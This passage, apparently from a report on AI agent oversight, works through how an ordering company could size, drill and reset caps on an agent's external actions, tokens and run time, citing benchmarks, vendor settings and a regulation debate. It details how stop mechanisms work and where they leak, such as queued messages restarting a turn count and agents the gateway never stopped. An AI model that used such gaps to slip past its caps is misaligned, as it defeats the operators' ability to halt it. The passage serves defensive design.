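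Somebody also has to find out what the agent did just before it stopped. In Chen and colleagues' design, the host freezes the interrupted subtask and checks the business records. If the host can't tell whether an action went through, it doesn't repeat the action. The ordering company would need the same rule for customer messages, because otherwise a second agent resuming the work could send them all again.

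A stand-down drill tests these steps. The company orders its agents to stop while they are busy, without warning the staff who must respond, and times how long the activity takes to end. It should do this on a copy of the ordering system, with sub-agents at work and a background program running. It should record the times of the last model call and the last external action, the state of the data, and whether anything has restarted by the next morning.

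The company can use the delay to calculate how much margin it needs. Sixteen fast sub-agents together take about 36 external actions a minute. If the last action comes 40 seconds after the order to stop, they will have taken about 24 more since the order. If the company wants no more than 50 actions and relies on a person to give the order, that person would have to give it after about 26. A gateway that refuses the 51st action before it goes out needs no margin, provided every action passes through it.

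Suspending passwords and access tokens may be the slowest step. SANS, which trains security staff, asks in a checklist how long a company would take to replace every credential, including those used by software, and when it last actually did so. A company that has a written procedure but has never carried it out doesn't know how long replacement would take.

Ten successful drills in a row would still leave it plausible that the stop fails about one time in four, by the same reasoning as for clean test runs. The drills also cover only the agents and programs that the company knows about. To look for others, the company can compare the gateway's records with the provider's bill for the hours after a drill. Any tokens on the bill that the gateway didn't record came from an agent it hadn't stopped.

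## Choosing the numbers and resetting them when the system changes

The ordering company can choose the numbers for its caps in five steps:

1. Decide how much harm it will accept, of what kind and over what period.
2. Calculate the cap that limits this harm most directly. This is the primary cap.
3. Add secondary caps on other quantities, using logs of runs that went well.
4. Stop the agent at whichever cap it reaches first.
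5. Check which cap that usually is, and whether the others could ever stop the agent.

The company should start with the harm the agent could do, because logs record only what it normally does. If good repairs take up to 60 external actions, a cap of 60 will let them finish, but the company can't tell from the logs whether 60 is safe.

### The primary cap

Suppose the company is most worried about wrong prices and messages, and accepts a 1% chance of at least one in each run. A person already approves any change to the payment system. If each external action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, the constant-risk formula gives the largest acceptable number of actions, N:

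1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N ≤ 0.01, so N ≤ ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 100

The primary cap is therefore 100 external actions, on one counter that covers the agent and all its sub-agents. An ordinary repair takes 40.

This number is only as reliable as the estimate of risk. If the company has a record of just 10,000 external actions, all harmless, the true risk could plausibly be 3 in 10,000. The cap would then be 33, which is too low for one repair. The company could test the agent further on a copy of the ordering system, or have a person check the work partway through.

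The risk from each run also adds up over a year. If the agent used all 100 actions in each of 250 runs a year, the company should expect two or three harmful actions a year, and the chance of at least one would be 92%. A company that can't accept this needs a lower tolerance per run or a cap on the yearly total.

### The token budget and the clock

For the token budget, suppose the company has logs of 100 successful repairs.

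| Token budget | Successful repairs that fit within it |
|---|---|
| 13 million | 55 |
| 16 million | 80 |
| 20 million | 95 |
| 26 million | 99 |
| 40 million | 100 |

A budget of 20 million tokens would interrupt five of these repairs. Raising it to 26 million would let four of them finish, but each stuck run would use up to 6 million more tokens, which would cost about $24 without caching. If there were ten stuck runs for every 100 successful repairs, the company would pay up to $240 to save four repairs, or $60 each, which is probably a good price. It might still choose 20 million, because no model in UK AISI's tests finished the simulated network takeover with less than 30 million, and 26 million leaves little margin below that.

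The log covers only 100 repairs, so the true share that needs more than 20 million tokens could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The log also contains no successful repair larger than the cap in force at the time. If the company always sets the new budget to fit 95% of logged successes, the budget will shrink at every reset. The company should therefore collect some logs under much looser caps, on a copy of the system.

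The time limit depends on how quickly a reviewer responds. Suppose the company wants any fault, such as a page that exposes customers' addresses, fixed within an hour of going live. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes after each stop to check and correct the work, the time limit should be 45 minutes. At night, when nobody responds until morning, no time limit meets the one-hour target, so every run has to end early enough for staff to check it before they leave.

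### Which cap stops the agent

At its usual pace, the ordering agent would use its budget of 20 million tokens in 38 minutes, after 190 model calls and about 51 external actions. The token budget would stop it first, because the clock limit is 45 minutes and the agent would take 75 minutes to reach the limit of 100 external actions.

The other two caps still protect against different faults. A script that messages every customer could hit the cap of 100 external actions within seconds while using hardly any tokens, and a hung command could hit the 45-minute cap without using any. A cap adds nothing if the company can't describe a run in which it would stop the agent before the other caps do.

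The tool-call budget in a November 2026 science benchmark fails this test. In *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve research problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Each attempt had a limit of 3,600 seconds, 1 million tokens and 200 messages, along with a declared budget of 200 tool calls. Every tool result counts as a message, as do the instructions and the model's replies, so an agent reaches 200 messages before it can make 200 tool calls. With one tool call per reply, it would make only about 100. Avanesyan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool-call budget never stops a run by itself.

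The one-hour limit stopped 15 of 36 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 14 with MiMo V2.5, but only 2 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The hour included time spent waiting for the provider to respond.

The same limits would affect the ordering agent differently. It would reach the limit of 1 million tokens by its 36th model call, after about seven minutes. It wouldn't reach 200 messages until about the 85th call, so the message, tool-call and time limits would never take effect. A company that copies limits from elsewhere has to repeat the fifth step for its own agent.

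### Limits in published settings

Most published limits serve purposes other than preventing harm. Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the manual page for starting Claude Code from a command line, lists a turn limit and a dollar limit, both of which apply only when Claude Code runs without an interactive session. There is no turn limit unless the user sets one. When spending reaches the dollar limit, recent versions do not start another sub-agent and stop any still running in the background. Under one input setting, a message waiting in the queue begins a new turn with its own limit, so the count can restart from zero.

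The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The first catches runaway loops, the second excessive work on one request, and the third sustained heavy use across many requests. It also recommends slowing agents as they approach the daily budget and keeping hard stops for individual runs that have gone wrong.

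Benchmarks use limits partly so that models compete on equal terms. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 10 hours and 5 million tokens to process millions of similar items, such as product listings. Answering each item with a large model would have taken far too much compute, so the agents had to build something that needed less, such as a small model or a program.

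| Where the limits apply | Limits | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code without an interactive session | Turns, unlimited by default; dollars | Cost, and probably stopping loops |
| Docker's agent software | Money, tokens and working time, all off by default | Cost |
| UK AISI's Inspect, example settings | 15 minutes per test, 3 minutes per command | Reliability |
| AWS guidance | Budgets per cycle, task and day, with no suggested amounts | Cost |
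| Avanesyan and colleagues | One hour, 1 million tokens, 200 messages | Equal conditions for models |
| Sonthalia and colleagues | 10 hours, 5 million weighted tokens | Equal conditions and low cost |

None of these limits was calculated from how much harm is tolerable, so none can be adopted as a safety cap as it stands. The token limits also aren't comparable with each other, because the science benchmark counts every token equally, while Sonthalia and colleagues count a written token as two and a cached token as a tenth of one. With caching, the ordering repair would use about 1.6 million tokens of Sonthalia and colleagues' 5-million-token limit, but it would exceed the science benchmark's limit of 1 million less than a quarter of the way through.

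### The cost of stopping good work

To measure how much good work is lost when a cap stops an agent, someone has to let similar runs continue past the cap. A record of how often the cap stops an agent doesn't show this.

A token limit set by Sonthalia and colleagues stopped 21 of 60 runs, eight of them before they had produced the required file of answers. The researchers repeated all 21, telling the agents the same budget but no longer enforcing it. Claude Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same task rose from 0.5 to 0.8, and its score for extracting product details doubled.

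But most weak results had other causes. The researchers compared each run with the score the same model got when it answered a sample of items one at a time. Before the repeats, 48 of the 60 runs fell clearly short of that score, and afterwards 47 still did. One agent read the first 49 lines of a file with millions of items, decided that this was the whole job, and stopped with nearly all its tokens unused. The repeats were also new attempts rather than continuations, so luck may explain part of the improvement.

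Avanesyan and colleagues loosened the limits on one physics problem to 2.5 hours, 2 million tokens and 500 messages. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times at each level of reasoning effort. At high effort, the average score rose from 0.84 to 0.94 and the lowest from 0.65 to 0.94. At low effort, the looser limits made no difference because the agent finished early anyway. But the looser runs also used different software to connect to the model. A fault had also kept the agents from using the graphics chip, which may have slowed them and caused some of the early stops, so the researchers don't credit the improvement to the larger budget.

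Agents can also work in ways that lose less when a cap stops them. Under the science benchmark's instructions, the agent must produce a valid answer early and keep it valid, so a limit cuts off only later improvements. The ordering agent could similarly finish and test one price list before starting the next. Pausing reduces the loss further. If the company pauses the agent at 20 million tokens, a reviewer can look at the five long repairs and grant more tokens to those going well.

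### Telling the agent its cap

An agent that knows its cap could plan to finish in time, but only if it can predict how much it still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models first solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions by searching, repaired software and managed a simulated warehouse, all without a budget. The researchers then replayed each record up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Because the researchers asked afterwards, the estimates didn't use up tokens during the task.

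The estimates were poor. On tasks that went on to succeed, Gemini had the best result, in the warehouse, where its estimated range contained the true figure 50% of the time. On software repairs, that rate was between 6.5% and 44%, depending on the model. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, estimates were too low more often than too high. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating.

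The models were also slow to recognise failure. In failed runs, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The tasks were small, with a limit of 2,500 tokens per puzzle, and newer models may estimate better. But Sonthalia and colleagues also tested newer models. The agents in their tests were given their budgets and could check them at any time, yet a third of the runs still hit the limit. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples through one model call after another, and the budget soon ran out.

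The ordering company should still tell the agent its cap, but the harness should track usage. At 16 million tokens, for example, the harness could tell the agent to finish the current change, start no new ones and write a note for the reviewer. In the company's log, 80 of 100 successful repairs would have finished before this warning.

The company could also stop or pause the agent when it declares a task impossible. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping at that point would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 30 of every 100 ordering repairs fail and each failure costs $52.50. The largest saving would be about $1,000 per 100 repairs. If the success rate also fell by 4.2 points, the company would lose about four successful repairs, so stopping would save money overall only if a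 repair were worth less than $240. Four hours of a skilled person's time would cost that much at $60 an hour, so pausing for a person to decide is probably better than stopping automatically.

### Three changes to the ordering system

The table shows how soon the ordering agent would reach each cap after three changes if it kept working without finishing. The sixteen sub-agents do separate repairs but share all three caps. The model in the last row makes the same calls as the original but reads and writes half as many tokens in each.

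| System | Minutes to 20 million tokens | Minutes to the clock limit | Minutes to 100 external actions | External actions at the first stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 38 | 45 | 75 | 51 |
| Agent that writes 2.5 times as fast | 23 | 45 | 45 | 51 |
| Sixteen fast sub-agents | 5 | 45 | 2.8 | 100 |
| Model that needs half the tokens | 36 | 45 | 50 | 73 |

The speed-up barely matters while the token budget is in force, because the agent still stops after about 51 external actions. But the clock alone would now allow 100 external actions, up from 60 with the original agent. The company can leave the clock at 45 minutes if it only needs to limit how long a fault can stay live. To also limit unchecked actions to 60, the company has to shorten it to 27 minutes.

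With sixteen sub-agents, the shared cap on external actions stops the work first. It still keeps the chance of harm at 1%, but each sub-agent stops about a sixth of the way through its repair. Giving each sub-agent its own cap of 100 would allow 1,600 external actions and a 15% chance of harm. Two complete repairs fit within the shared cap, so the company could run two between checks. Running all sixteen would take 640 external actions. The company would have to accept a 6% chance of harm or, to keep it at 1%, show that the risk per action is below about 1 in 64,000. If the sixteen sub-agents divided one repair among themselves, they might still take about 40 external actions in total, which is within the cap.

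The third change makes the token budget too loose. The new model could take 73 external actions instead of 51 before reaching the old budget of 20 million tokens, and a budget of 10 million would bring the number back to 51. The new model might also need proportionally fewer tokens for a break-in. If the network takeover took 15 million tokens instead of 30 million, it would fit within the old budget.

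Of the three caps, only the one on external actions allows the same number of changes to the live system in every row. But a new model may pose a different risk per action, and the old model's clean record is weak evidence about the new one. The company should therefore recalculate this cap too whenever it changes models.

### Changes that should trigger a reset

| Change | What the company should recalculate |
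|---|---|
| New model or model version | The risk per action and every cap |
| Faster writing, faster tools or a faster provider | The clock, and any limit on actions per minute |
| A different reasoning setting or way of shortening the context | The token budget |
| More sub-agents, or sub-agents that can start others | Shared totals, and any limit on actions per minute |
| New tools, wider access rights or permission to write scripts | What counts as an external action, and the risk of each |
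| New prices or caching | Any cap in dollars |
| A new kind of task | The risk per action and the logs behind the token budget |
| Fewer reviewers, or different working hours | The clock, and any limit on actions per minute |
| A harmful action or a near miss | The risk per action and the primary cap |

Some of these changes take only a moment, so the person making them may not think about the caps. AWS recommends building a cost review into the software release process, so that it happens before a company adds an expensive tool, upgrades a model or lets the agent do more by itself. The ordering company could check all its caps in the same review and hold back each change until someone has confirmed or replaced every number.

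It should also track how often each cap stops a run. If the token budget normally interrupts 5% of good repairs and suddenly interrupts 20% or none, something has changed, even if nobody recorded a change.

### Whether regulators should require caps

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it is too early to mandate particular forms of oversight, such as having a person approve every action. It reasoned that experienced users shift from approving each step to interrupting when needed, so such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argued that rules should focus instead on whether people are in a position to intervene.

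Its evidence comes mostly from software work, where people can test the results before using them. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Claude Code asks users to approve actions by default, so the shift may partly reflect users changing that setting. The data describe how people supervise agents but don't measure whether one method prevents more harm than another.

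The complaint about friction applies only weakly to numerical caps, because a cap requires nothing from a person until the agent reaches it. Approving every external action in 100 ordering repairs would take 4,000 decisions, while the company's token budget would interrupt five of those repairs.

But the concern about acting too early applies strongly to a number written into law. A legal limit of 45 minutes would allow the original ordering agent 60 external actions, the faster one 100, and sixteen fast sub-agents 1,600 in total. A legal limit on external actions would take longer to become outdated, but the same number would be too strict for an agent that corrects typing errors and too loose for one that moves money.

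A defender of fixed caps can answer that the law could let each company choose its own number. The company would have to record how much harm it will tolerate and how it calculated the cap, then repeat the calculation after listed changes. An inspector could check those records and the counter's log far more easily than whether a supervisor was "in a position" to intervene. A cap also works on unattended overnight runs, which Anthropic's figures on interruptions don't cover because they come from interactive sessions.

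Anthropic also counts an agent's own questions as a form of oversight, and found that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A defender of caps can reply that a cap applies whether or not the agent notices a problem. Stopping to ask depends on noticing one, and the models that Lin and colleagues tested usually noticed failure late.

The defender makes a convincing case for requiring companies to set and justify a cap, but not for requiring the same number for everyone. A company could easily satisfy this requirement on paper by choosing a cap that its agents never reach, like the limit of 200 tool calls in the science benchmark. A regulator could make this harder by asking for a test run in which each cap stops the agent.
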